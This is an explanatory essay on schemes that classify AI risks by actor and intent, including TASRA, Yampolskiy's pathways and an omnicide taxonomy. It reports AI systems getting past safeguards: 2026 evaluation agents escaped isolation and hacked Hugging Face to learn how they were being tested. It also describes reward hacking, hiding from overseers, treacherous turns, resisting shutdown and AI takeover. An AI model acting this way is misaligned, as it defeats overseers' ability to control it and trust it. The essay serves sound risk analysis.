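# Classifying AI Risks by Actor and Intent

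## Actors, intent and the first schemes for sorting AI risks

A classification of AI risks by actor and intent sorts large-scale harms from artificial intelligence (AI) by who causes them and whether they do so on purpose. The more familiar method sorts harms by type, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sorting by type may be enough for a hospital preparing for mass casualties, but people trying to prevent an attack need to know who might carry it out.

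A blackout that leaves a large region without electricity for a week is a single type of harm, an infrastructure failure, but it could have at least five causes. A state might have used an AI system to find weaknesses in the grid's control software and attacked them during a war. A criminal group might have done the same for ransom. A lone person with a grievance might have had an AI model write the malicious code. An AI agent (a system that takes sequences of actions towards a goal, with tools and little supervision) might have cut the power to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Or the blackout might have been an accident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an agent running the grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

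These cases are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Sanctions might deter a state, but they can't stop a worn transmission line from failing. Shah and colleagues group risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against malicious people differ from defences against a malicious AI system. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, sorts them by accountability for a similar reason. Knowing whose actions lead to a risk helps in deciding where to look for new risks and which policies might work. The drawback of sorting by cause is that causes are harder to observe than harms. A blackout is obvious, but investigators may take months to find out who or what caused it.

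### Actors and grades of intent

The actor is the person, organisation, state or AI system whose decisions a scheme treats as driving the harm. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) give a typical list in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four kinds of actor that could intend omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans: states, institutions, individuals and AI itself. Institutions include private companies, such as a robotics firm with its own fleet of armed drones, and individuals include small groups.

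Intent comes in degrees, and criminal law has a careful account of them. The Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for American criminal statutes, makes guilt depend on whether a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently; The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, reproduces the provision. The summary in Legal Realist's *Mens Rea* gives the tests:

- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
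- **Knowledge:** the person is practically certain that the conduct will cause the result.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- **Negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk, and falls grossly short of the care that a reasonable person would take.

Purpose and knowledge are easy to confuse. LawShelf, a site with online law courses, illustrates the difference with the case of Wilma, who bombs an airliner to kill two passengers, Fred and Betty. All hundred people on board die. Wilma kills Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, since she does not want their deaths but knows they will follow. Ethicists call harm that an agent expects but does not aim at a "foreseen side effect". Purposeful harm includes harm the agent wants for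 its own sake and harm that serves as a means to something else. Many moral philosophers think the distinction matters morally. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when aiming at it would be wrong.

All four grades can occur in the blackout. A state that causes it because it wants the city dark acts with purpose. If the state wants only to cut power to an airbase, but knows that a hospital on the same line will lose power too, the hospital's outage is a foreseen side effect. A utility that saw its AI agent overload lines in trials and deploys it anyway is reckless, and one that skipped trials that any careful operator would have run is negligent.

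A scheme with only two categories, intended and unintended, has to divide these grades somewhere. The harm to the hospital counts as intended if knowledge is enough, but as unintended if intent requires purpose. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's statute *General requirements of culpability* reserves "intentionally" for results that are the person's conscious object and treats knowledge as a separate grade. This shows that requiring purpose is a reasonable reading, though legal usage doesn't settle the question outside the law.

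### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk

Misuse is harm caused by a person deliberately using an AI system to do damage. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the user acts against the developer's intent. This narrows the term considerably, because it excludes a state that builds its own AI weapon and uses it as designed.

An accident is a harm that no person involved intended. Some people dislike the word because it seems to excuse the developer. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places catastrophes caused by negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, disagrees that the word has this connotation, at least where someone has deployed a product. He observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX incidents accidents and blame Boeing for them. It seems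 best to treat intent and blame as separate questions. Reckless and negligent harms are accidents in the sense that nobody intended them, but somebody may still be very much to blame.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. An article in the homeland security publication HSToday points out that modern machine-learning systems develop their own strategies for reaching objectives, and that these objectives can be "mis-specified" or "learned incorrectly". Two well-known mechanisms roughly match these two faults. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. For example, a grid agent rewarded for a low number of reported outages might learn to block the reports. In goal misgeneralisation, the measure is sound, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same score in training,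 and keeps pursuing it when circumstances change. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" more strictly, for cases where the system causes harm knowingly. The agent that burned out the worn line did not do so knowingly, so they call its error a "mistake".

Structural risk arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, even if none of them intends harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out structural risks. One of their examples is that AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence. Shah and colleagues call a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. For example, if a dozen utilities each hand their electricity trading to fast AI systems because their rivals have, the systems' reactions to one another could bring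 down the grid, and fixing any one system would not remove the danger.

### Exhaustive and mutually exclusive categories

A scheme's categories are exhaustive if every case falls into at least one of them, and mutually exclusive if no case falls into more than one. Yes-or-no questions make exhaustiveness fairly easy, since one of the two answers must hold. Critch and Tsimerman first ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the omnicide. If not, the case is unintentional; if so, they ask whose intent it was. This gives five categories, which they describe as exhaustive.

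The categories can still overlap, because a state and an AI system might both intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman therefore assign each case to the first category on their list that fits it. This gives every case exactly one category, though which one depends partly on the order of the list. States come before AI, so if a government starts a war and an AI system widens it with its own intent to kill, the case counts as omnicide by a state.

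Shah and colleagues claim neither property for their four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks). They expect mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. They would then apply the defences for both areas. This is a reasonable choice for a developer planning safeguards, but the overlap makes incidents harder to count.

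A scheme can be exhaustive without being useful. Critch and Russell remark that one could sort risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. This would cover every case, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### Threat sources in computer security

Computer security had a scheme of this kind before large-scale AI risk became a policy subject. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology numbers SP 800-30, contains a table of threat sources, meaning whatever can set off a harmful event in an organisation's information systems. It has four types:

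- **Adversarial** sources are individuals, groups, organisations or nation-states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on computers. The table subdivides all but the last. Individuals may be outsiders or insiders, for instance, and organisations may be competitors, suppliers, partners or customers.
- **Accidental** sources are users and administrators who make errors in their everyday work.
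- **Structural** sources are failures of equipment, software, or controls such as cooling, through ageing, depleted resources or conditions outside the expected range.
- **Environmental** sources are disasters, and failures of infrastructure that the organisation depends on but does not control.

NIST uses "structural" for sources such as a failing hard disk, not for incentives among many actors. It also draws the boundaries between actors differently from Critch and Tsimerman. NIST counts a gang of ten hackers as a group, while Critch and Tsimerman would put it under individuals.

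The guide states that one event can have several possible sources. A server may go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Assessors rate adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, but rate all other sources only on their range of effects. The intent scale runs from an adversary who wants to disrupt or deface computer systems and does not worry about detection to one who seeks to destroy a core function of the organisation. It has little in common with the grades in the Model Penal Code, because it assumes that the adversary acts with purpose and measures how much damage he wants to do and how carefully he hides.

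The table is also written from the standpoint of the organisation under threat. It lists bombing, earthquakes and electrical power outages as environmental sources. A blackout is therefore environmental for a hospital, whoever caused it, but may be adversarial, accidental or structural for the utility.

The table has no row for software that acts on its own account. Its adversaries are all people or groups of people, and it lists software only as something that can fail. If an AI agent cut the power to further its own aim, the table would put it in the same category as a failing disk. This omission was understandable in 2012, but the table cannot be applied to AI without changes.

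### Yampolskiy's pathways to dangerous AI

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, built a scheme specifically for AI. It classifies how a system becomes dangerous by timing and cause. The system can acquire the dangerous property before or after deployment. The cause can be external, through deliberate action ("on purpose"), poor design ("by mistake") or the surroundings ("environment"), or internal, when the system modifies itself ("independently"). Together, the two variables form a grid of eight cells, and Yampolskiy gives examples for each.

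| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access sabotages the software | A hacker flips a sign in the objective of a cancer-curing system, which then tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a spoken command and carries out the wrong one |
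| Environment | Researchers extract a complete AI from a signal picked up in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence | A cosmic ray flips the single bit responsible for the system's friendliness |
| Independently | A "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself develops goals of its own | A system passes every test for years while it waits to take over |

The examples vary widely in plausibility, and Yampolskiy himself calls the flipped bit highly unlikely. He is mainly interested in the top row. Most safety work at the time dealt with poor design, but he argued that malevolent design was the more important problem, for two reasons. First, a malicious designer can deliberately build in every other kind of flaw. Second, sceptics who dismiss AI dangers as side effects that may never appear cannot say this of a system that somebody made dangerous on purpose. These are good reasons to think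 that such a system would be hard to defend against, but they don't show how often anyone would build one.

Yampolskiy writes that most of the problems could fit in several cells, and that he put each where it was most likely to occur. A dangerous property can also enter both before and after deployment, and the line between these stages blurs for a system that keeps improving itself. Critch and Russell later objected that Yampolskiy assumes a system's creators share a single intention. His scheme has still been influential, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from MIT, used it as the starting point for its own causal taxonomy.

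Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, applied a reduced version of the scheme to real events and met some difficulties. They kept only two causes, on purpose and by mistake, and divided each by whether it arose before or after deployment, which gave four categories. They classified the case of a fraudster who cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000 as on purpose, before deployment. They classified facial recognition that misidentifies people from under-represented groups as by mistake, also before deployment. They concede that the timing is sometimes unclear, and that in a few cases the choice between purpose and mistake depends on the ethical views of whoever is classifying. They also describe a failed coup in Gabon that rested partly on a false belief that an official video of the president was a deepfake. The mere existence of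 the technology had made the belief credible, and they treat the episode as part of an outlier pattern that can recur without any further actor.

Misalignment poses a different problem, because Yampolskiy's full grid splits it across categories. Goals that conflict with human values come under "by mistake", and so does an AI that kills people to protect itself. The goals that a self-improving system develops come under "independently", as does a system that waits for its chance to act, a scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. In principle, the categories differ in whether the dangerous property came from outside the system or from its changes to itself. But a model that picks up an unwanted aim in training fits neither description well, since its developers ran the training but didn't choose the aim.

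Suppose the agent behind the blackout cut the power in pursuit of an aim like that. The harm could be classed as an accident, because no person intended it, or as an intentional harm by the AI system, because the agent acted deliberately, so far as that word applies to software. Such cases could also have their own category. The schemes that came after Yampolskiy's differ most in where they place harm caused by a misaligned system.

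## The view that only people have intentions, so misalignment is an accident

The simplest way to classify harm from a misaligned system is as an accident. People who do so hold that only those who can answer for their actions have intentions. If a man cuts the power to a city, others can ask him why, weigh his reasons, and punish him in the hope of deterring others. None of this works on a software agent that runs the grid, because it has no money to fine and no liberty to lose. Investigators therefore have to ask whether the people who built, deployed or instructed the agent wanted the blackout. If none of them did, the design or the oversight failed, and it is more useful to find and repair that failure. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took this view at a panel that Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're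 coming for your company."

The view also has a practical advantage, because investigators can read a company's emails and test reports and question its engineers, but they have no equally settled way to establish what a model was aiming at. People who hold the view can still accept that systems do surprising things. In an article from Georgia Tech, a researcher named Mueller argues that people always direct AI towards a goal or train it towards one. A critic might answer that training can produce a goal nobody chose, but someone who holds the accident view would call that a fault in the training process.

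### Accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an influential technical version of the view. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design of AI systems. In its fuller definition, a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Both definitions depend on what the designer had in mind, not on what the system was trying to do.

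The paper sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. Or the designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often. Or the objective may be right, while the system makes bad decisions because its training data were poor or its model was too simple. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates each fault:

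- It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect).
- Its reward is for an office free of messes, so it switches off its vision and finds none (reward hacking).
- It can't ask about every stray object, and has to work out for itself that a phone matters more than a sweet wrapper (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
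- It takes habits that worked in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

In another of the paper's examples of reward hacking, the robot might hide from people so that they can't tell it about new messes. This is more awkward because most people would call a cleaner who did this deceitful. Amodei and colleagues count the robot's behaviour as an accident, like the broken vase, because the designer wanted a clean office and got something else.

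*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* kept the discussion at this level because public debate about AI accidents had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. It argued that such scenarios led to needless and imprecise speculation, though its own example of a robot is also imaginary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the paper's problems to real use cases and identified aspects of those cases that existing frameworks did not handle adequately.

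The definition is also ambiguous, because "unintended" and "unexpected" are different conditions. If a designer foresees a harm, does not want it and goes ahead anyway, the harm is unintended but not unexpected.

### Accident or misuse

If only people can intend harm, two categories seem to be enough. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rob Bensinger states the rule that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities in every area, does something sufficiently bad, its developers either intended this or didn't. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, thinks the distinction is valuable mainly for newcomers. When they hear that AI might kill everyone, they tend to assume that somebody would want it to, and he says they still assume this after he has corrected them 25 times. Calling the outcome an accident at least makes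 it clear that nobody has to want it.

Bensinger also has a rule for a mixed case, in which someone tries to become dictator with the help of an AI, fails to align it, and loses control of it. Bensinger counts the resulting disaster as an accident, because it doesn't matter what you wanted from an AI that you can't steer. This is sensible for prevention, since a well-meaning developer in the same position would have lacked the same safeguard. But it is an odd way to judge the people involved, because it puts someone who set out to do great harm in the same category as someone who set out to cure a disease.

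David Krueger, whose post started the discussion, thinks the dichotomy is almost never useful. He grants that it probably served Amodei and colleagues well enough, because they wanted to show that misuse is not the only danger. But he expects "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment" to be common, and he asks Bensinger whether "intend" means the developers sought the outcome or only could have predicted it. In his opinion, "A known side-effect is not an accident." His question matters because a two-way division has no agreed place for a developer who knows the danger and carries on.

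### The TASRA decision tree

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell include a category for this developer but still classify harms by what people expected and wanted. They start by asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those actions were unified, and whether they were deliberate.

Critch and Russell take their method from fault-tree analysis, citing a 1961 Bell Labs study of launch-control safety. A safety engineer starts with the failure to be avoided and splits it into two branches according to whether some condition holds, such as whether a backup generator started. The engineer then splits each branch again, so that the endpoints cover every way the failure could happen. Engineers mostly ask whether a component is working, but Critch and Russell ask about the state of mind of the technology's creators. The failure at the root of their tree is any society-scale harm from AI.

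| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Go on |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Go on |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Go on |
| Do they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | Go on |
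| Are they primarily acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Type 6: state weaponisation |

Type 1 catches the harms for which no single institution is responsible. The other five assume that somebody is.

**Type 2, bigger than expected.** A team builds a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. Users in a six-month trial like it, so the team releases a free version, and soon more than half of people in their twenties take its advice regularly. The bot often suggests getting some distance from the source of stress. Friends take this suggestion much more seriously when they all get it, which the trial didn't reveal because it hadn't recruited whole groups of friends. Many leave their jobs or colleges together, and unemployment rises. Critch and Russell's remedy is to build systems that predict and limit their own impact, and that act more cautiously the more copies are running.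 For example, a bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park does no harm, but a million copies giving the same advice would overcrowd the park.

In **Type 3 (worse than expected)**, the creators want a large effect and get a bad one. For example, a company with over a billion users adds a feature to its email service that drafts replies and privately explains to users why it suggests them. The feature learns from whether users send the drafts, and they send more when the explanation makes them nervous, such as a warning that a friend might take offence. Over several years, the feature teaches much of the population to keep secrets and distrust one another, though nobody at the company designed it to. The creators later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, instead of measuring only how much they used the product.

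In the example of Type 4, wilful indifference, a firm called X-corp runs an automated system that tries out changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The system learns to make users cause one another problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One of them gets an outside body to audit the company. The auditors can't make sense of the system and find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, and X-corp keeps growing.

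Types 5 and 6 cover weaponisation by criminals and by states. Critch and Russell tell no stories for these types because they think deliberate harm is easy to imagine. Criminals might adapt delivery-drone software to carry explosives, or alter a therapy program to inflict trauma. Scrambling a program's code could stop a thief from removing its safety check, but Critch and Russell say the rigorous methods are still too inefficient to use. For states, they worry that drones built to fight other drones could soon kill people on a large scale. Their suggested remedies here are more political, such as AI tools to help countries negotiate treaties or share control of powerful systems.

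Some misuse does not clearly fit Type 5 or Type 6. The questions are about a technology's creators, and whoever wrote the delivery-drone software meant no harm, so that example belongs in Type 5 only if someone who modifies a system counts as one of its creators. In another story from the paper, a social media company generates a large body of artificial hate speech to train a filter. Someone accidentally leaks it, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse it. They act deliberately, but the story illustrates Type 2 because the company never expected the data to affect society.

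### Misalignment under "worse than expected"

None of the six types is for an AI system with aims of its own. Critch and Russell discuss alignment under Type 3, where they describe what can go wrong when one person delegates a task to one system. If the system learns entirely from the user's feedback, it may do well by tricking the user into thinking it is more helpful than it is. If its measure of success rises with use, it may create new problems that make the user depend on it, which they call racketeering. It also has an incentive to stop the user from turning it off. Critch and Russell classify such a system, like the email feature, as a product that turned out worse than its makers hoped, whereas other writers present its behaviour as the mark of a hostile machine.

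The remedy Critch and Russell discuss fits this classification because it changes the system's design. In an "assistance game", the system's objective is to serve a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and has to learn them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person is then a poor strategy because it corrupts the information the system learns from. Critch and Russell acknowledge that this can still fail if the designers specify the game wrongly, and that in its simplest form it doesn't address systems that change what people want.

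Misalignment can also fall under other types in the tree. If the creators of a misaligned system expected it to have little effect on society, the harm is Type 2. In one of the Type 3 stories, a dispute-mediation tool kept governments dependent on it by making their agreements ever more complicated. X-corp's software learned the same tactic, and its case is Type 4 only because its managers heard the complaints and carried on. The tree classifies by accountability, so a warning that reaches the managers can change a system's type without any change to its code. This makes the tree less useful to an engineer, who needs to know what the software is doing and may not care what the managers knew.

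### Between intent and accident

Wilful indifference lies between accident and misuse because the AI's creators expect a substantial risk of harm but do not intend harm. The harm is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, such as profit or influence. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, Type 4 covers both knowledge and recklessness. Calling X-corp's conduct misuse seems wrong because nobody there wanted to hurt users, but the managers knew enough that "accident", at least in Krueger's sense, seems wrong too.

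Giving such cases their own type is probably the tree's main improvement over the two-way division, because the remedies differ. Better testing might have been enough for the email company, which would have changed course if it had known about the harm. X-corp already knew, so for Type 4 Critch and Russell recommend outside pressure, including regulation, professional codes and audits. They also recommend AI systems whose decisions people can interpret, so that audits can detect problems.

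The tree is less precise about negligence. A company that skips tests any careful developer would have run may sincerely expect no harm, and the tree then puts its case in Type 3, along with that of a company that tested thoroughly and was unlucky. Because the third question is about what the creators expected, not what they should have expected, a company could even stay out of Type 4 by deliberately not investigating whether its system would cause harm.

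A question about what a system's creators expected or intended has a clear answer only if they shared a state of mind. Critch and Russell call Yampolskiy's scheme non-exhaustive because it presumes "a unified intention" among the creators. If several AI systems with different objectives are involved, the creators may have no common intent. Critch and Russell's example of diffuse responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. The algorithms' owners had no shared purpose to classify as deliberate or mistaken.

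The criticism is mostly fair. Yampolskiy mentions that groups of AIs may become dangerous together even if each is safe alone, but he places this under the independent development of self-improving systems, and the trading algorithms were not such systems. However, Types 2 to 6 rest on the same presumption. Critch and Russell avoid the objection by asking about unity first and assigning every case without it to Type 1, which they describe as a hedge against gaps in the other types.

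### The dispute over the word "rogue"

In 2026 the question of who acts became a public argument over the word "rogue". During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and entered the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this and that Google admitted its Gemini program had hacked three companies. Reports of other intrusions followed, and many people called the agents "rogue". Critics replied that the word shifts blame from the companies to the software.

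The most powerful of these critics is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports that he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and claimed that audit trails have shown the systems carrying out instructions. The conservative site Townhall quotes him at greater length in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), where he compares an agent to a hammer and says that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

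Ferguson has an institutional interest here, since his agency polices businesses and he wants to use the powers it already has. He also doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But he has not always favoured penalising developers. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls that two years earlier Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing a toolmaker for what other people might do with its product. The two positions are consistent if responsibility lies with whoever directs the tool, which was the customer in Rytr's case and the developer in the 2026 tests.

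Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, makes the engineering version of the argument in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026). He describes the models as "mathematical optimization engines" without agency, malice or free will. He argues that a model that misbehaves is almost always doing what it was optimised to do, through a shortcut its developers didn't anticipate. He holds the developer responsible for the model's basic safety and the business that deploys it responsible for the access it grants. Montel has a commercial interest in recommending tighter permissions, isolation and monitoring, because his company sells security, though that doesn't make the advice bad.

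The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the word "rogue" implies an agent independently decided to do something forbidden. In the incidents involving Australian and American government websites, he sees no sign that OpenAI had forbidden its agents to hack. He thinks the word lets AI companies avoid responsibility, and he wants Congress to regulate them.

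These critics don't agree on what happened. Ferguson's hammer analogy suggests that somebody aimed the tool at what it hit, which would make the incidents misuse or something close to it. Montel describes a design failure, which is an accident. The Hugging Face case fits Montel's account better. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the panel Keith covered that the agents had turned a software package manager into a message board and coordinated their work on it. He said they targeted Hugging Face to get information about how OpenAI was evaluating them. OpenAI had set the goal, but the agents found their own way to pursue it, and nothing in Mehta's account suggests that anyone told them to do it that way. Higgins's point about missing prohibitions doesn't apply here either, because OpenAI had controls in place and the agents got past them. He may be right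 about the government websites, but he infers the lack of a prohibition largely from the wording of a post by OpenAI's chief executive.

The word "rogue" also probably does little to excuse anyone. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) states that AI systems are "literally going rogue", and its author, who has warned of AI takeover for over a decade, is no apologist for the companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, uses the term for systems that people might build unwittingly because alignment is hard, so the builders still have a role. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, describes a growing coalition that wants companies to be legally responsible when their systems go rogue. OpenAI's own explanation of the Hugging Face attack, quoted by the law firm Dickinson Wright in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), avoids the word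 but still makes the models the subject of the sentence, saying they were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Byrnes gives a similar answer to Krueger's complaint that the word "accident" excuses developers. He points out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

### Accidents that find a way round safeguards

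The main objection to the accident view is that a misaligned system can look for ways around a safeguard, which an ordinary accident does not do. This is true regardless of who is to blame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this distinction in its definitions. In an accident, people or AI systems make decisions that lead to harm "without realizing the consequences", whereas in misalignment a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Its model of an accident is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which crashed because of a single missing hyphen. An error like that stays in place while engineers search for it, whereas a cleaning robot that hides from people can move to avoid them.

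The difference affects how well safety measures work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recommends several for accidents, including layered defences, testing, and staged deployment. Suppose an engineer sets up three checks, each of which misses one fault in ten. If the misses are independent, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. That calculation doesn't apply to a system that keeps trying until it finds a gap in every check, or that behaves well whenever it detects a test. An engineer who classifies the risk from such a system as an accident may still rely on the one-in-a-thousand estimate.

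A defender of the accident view can reply that looking for gaps does not require intent. Bacteria evolve ways round antibiotics without intending to, and doctors blame overprescription and change how they use the drugs. Similarly, training that rewards results tends to favour whatever achieves them, including ways round a barrier. This was already the explanation for the hiding robot in 2016. People are still the ones who can remedy the problem, by changing the reward, restricting the system's access or declining to deploy it.

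This reply seems right about responsibility. A system's ability to get past a safeguard does not by itself show that it has intentions, and it does not excuse anyone at the company. The objection still holds for engineering, because safeguards against a system that works around them have to differ from safeguards against a worn transmission line. Anyone who calls both accidents therefore needs to divide the category further, as Shah and colleagues do when they separate misalignment from mistakes.

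The reply also affects developers, who can't keep calling circumvention unexpected if it is a predictable result of optimisation. Deven Desai, in *The ‘War Games’ problem*, argues that computer scientists have long understood the danger of giving an agent a goal without controlling what it may do. Critch and Russell open their paper with a public statement, signed by AI executives among others, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If an executive signed it and their system then caused a catastrophe, they could hardly claim to have expected no substantial risk. On the TASRA tree, that catastrophe would be a case of wilful indifference.

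## The view that an AI system can be the harmful actor

Critch and Russell's 2023 tree has no branch for a system with aims of its own, but the omnicide taxonomy Critch published with Tsimerman two years later does. Critch and Tsimerman look for an intent to kill in AI systems as well as in people and their organisations, and they allow that an AI system may be the only one to have it. Shah and colleagues ask about knowledge instead of intent, but they also give misaligned systems their own category. Their diagram of the four areas lists the main driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary".

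People who take this view can still hold a company liable for what its system does. They claim that anyone trying to prevent harm needs to know where the harmful decisions came from, and that with capable systems these will sometimes come from the software. Whether software can have intentions in any full sense is disputed, but some schemes that treat it as an actor do not require it to have them.

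### The omnicide taxonomy

Critch and Tsimerman wrote for people who hear that AI might cause human extinction and reply "But how?" They think preventing omnicide requires some common knowledge that it could happen, but that anyone who raises the subject can sound fantastical even if everyone privately finds it plausible. They propose no remedies because most depend on who should have the power to prevent omnicide, which they consider a political question outside the paper's scope. They also exclude extinction through falling birth rates.

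The classification depends first on whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths, and then on whose intent it was. If a case fits several categories, the first-match rule assigns it to the earliest one on the list. Unintentional omnicide could go anywhere on the list, since a case can't both have and lack an intent to kill. The order matters only among the four kinds of actor, and AI is the last of these. An omnicide therefore counts as the work of an AI system only if no state, institution or individual fits.

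Critch and Tsimerman's transferred-intent rule covers cases where someone means to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies. They count the whole omnicide as intentional because it began with an intent to kill. They compare this to homicide law, where, as they describe it, a murder that kills a crowd as collateral damage counts entirely as mass murder. The textbook case of transferred intent is narrower. A gunman aims at one person, misses, and kills a bystander. In the case of Wilma's airliner bomb, the Model Penal Code separates the two deaths she aimed at from the ninety-eight she only foresaw. Critch and Tsimerman's rule would make all hundred deaths intentional, even if she had thought the other seats were empty.

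The claim to be exhaustive holds for the first step, but for the second it depends on whether the list of actors is complete. Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals concerns a relatively small group that is neither a nation-state nor a large institution. A movement of several million people who wanted to end humanity but had no organisation would be too large to fit this description and would not be an institution. One could stretch either category to include it, so the gap is small.

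### The five scenarios

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with a story:

- Unintentional omnicide: Robots win legal rights, take over the workforce and then politics, and become the main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy. Some protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests".
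- States: Automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they trade less, arm more, and leave the defence of their borders to huge fleets of drones with pre-programmed "red lines". One violation sets off an excessive automatic response, which crosses another red line, and the conflict grows into a global war that kills almost everyone.
- Institutions: Robotics companies with their own mines, factories and robot fleets come into armed conflict with governments. After an attack on another company, one of them releases lethal pathogens, keeping back a vaccine to protect its staff and to bargain with. The bargaining fails and most people die.
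- Individuals: Commercial world simulators let people act out atrocities and compete to commit the worst ones, and the wish to destroy humanity becomes more common. Groups of would-be killers rehearse a global attack in simulation, together with their AI systems, until they have worked out the problems, and then they launch it.
- AI: A social media AI that has acquired a human-like desire to survive gets an employee of another company to hand over the code of an AGI, and the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. People who accept them as a government defeat those who don't in a world war. Once the systems can run an economy without people, they harvest the survivors, along with the rest of the biosphere, for materials and fuel.

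### Applying the rules to the scenarios

The state scenario fits its label poorly, because nobody in it wants the final war. Governments promote fighting between drones partly because it spares human lives. Leaders tighten their red lines to look tough in negotiations, then find it hard to reverse the escalation and fear that doing so will look weak. The label could still be correct under the transferred-intent rule if a leader who sets a red line thereby intends to kill whoever crosses it. This seems true of most military deterrence. But if the leaders expected drones to destroy only other drones, they may not have intended to kill anyone, and the omnicide would be unintentional. Shah and colleagues would probably call it structural, since no single leader could have prevented the war just by behaving differently.

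The unintentional scenario has the opposite problem. Critch and Tsimerman introduce it as a story in which nobody has the goal of killing humans, but the machines kill the protesters deliberately. One defense of the label is that most people die of hunger, which the killings did not cause. But the protesters were trying to regain political control, and if they had succeeded, they might have kept the farms going.

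The hunger is a foreseen side effect. Critch and Tsimerman write that many people accept the deaths as inevitable, and whoever covers the last fields with solar panels can presumably see what will follow. Since Critch and Tsimerman still call the omnicide unintentional, they must require purpose, not just knowledge, at the first step. It is odd that these foreseen deaths count as unintentional when, under the transferred-intent rule, aiming at a single death makes all the resulting deaths intentional, including those nobody foresaw.

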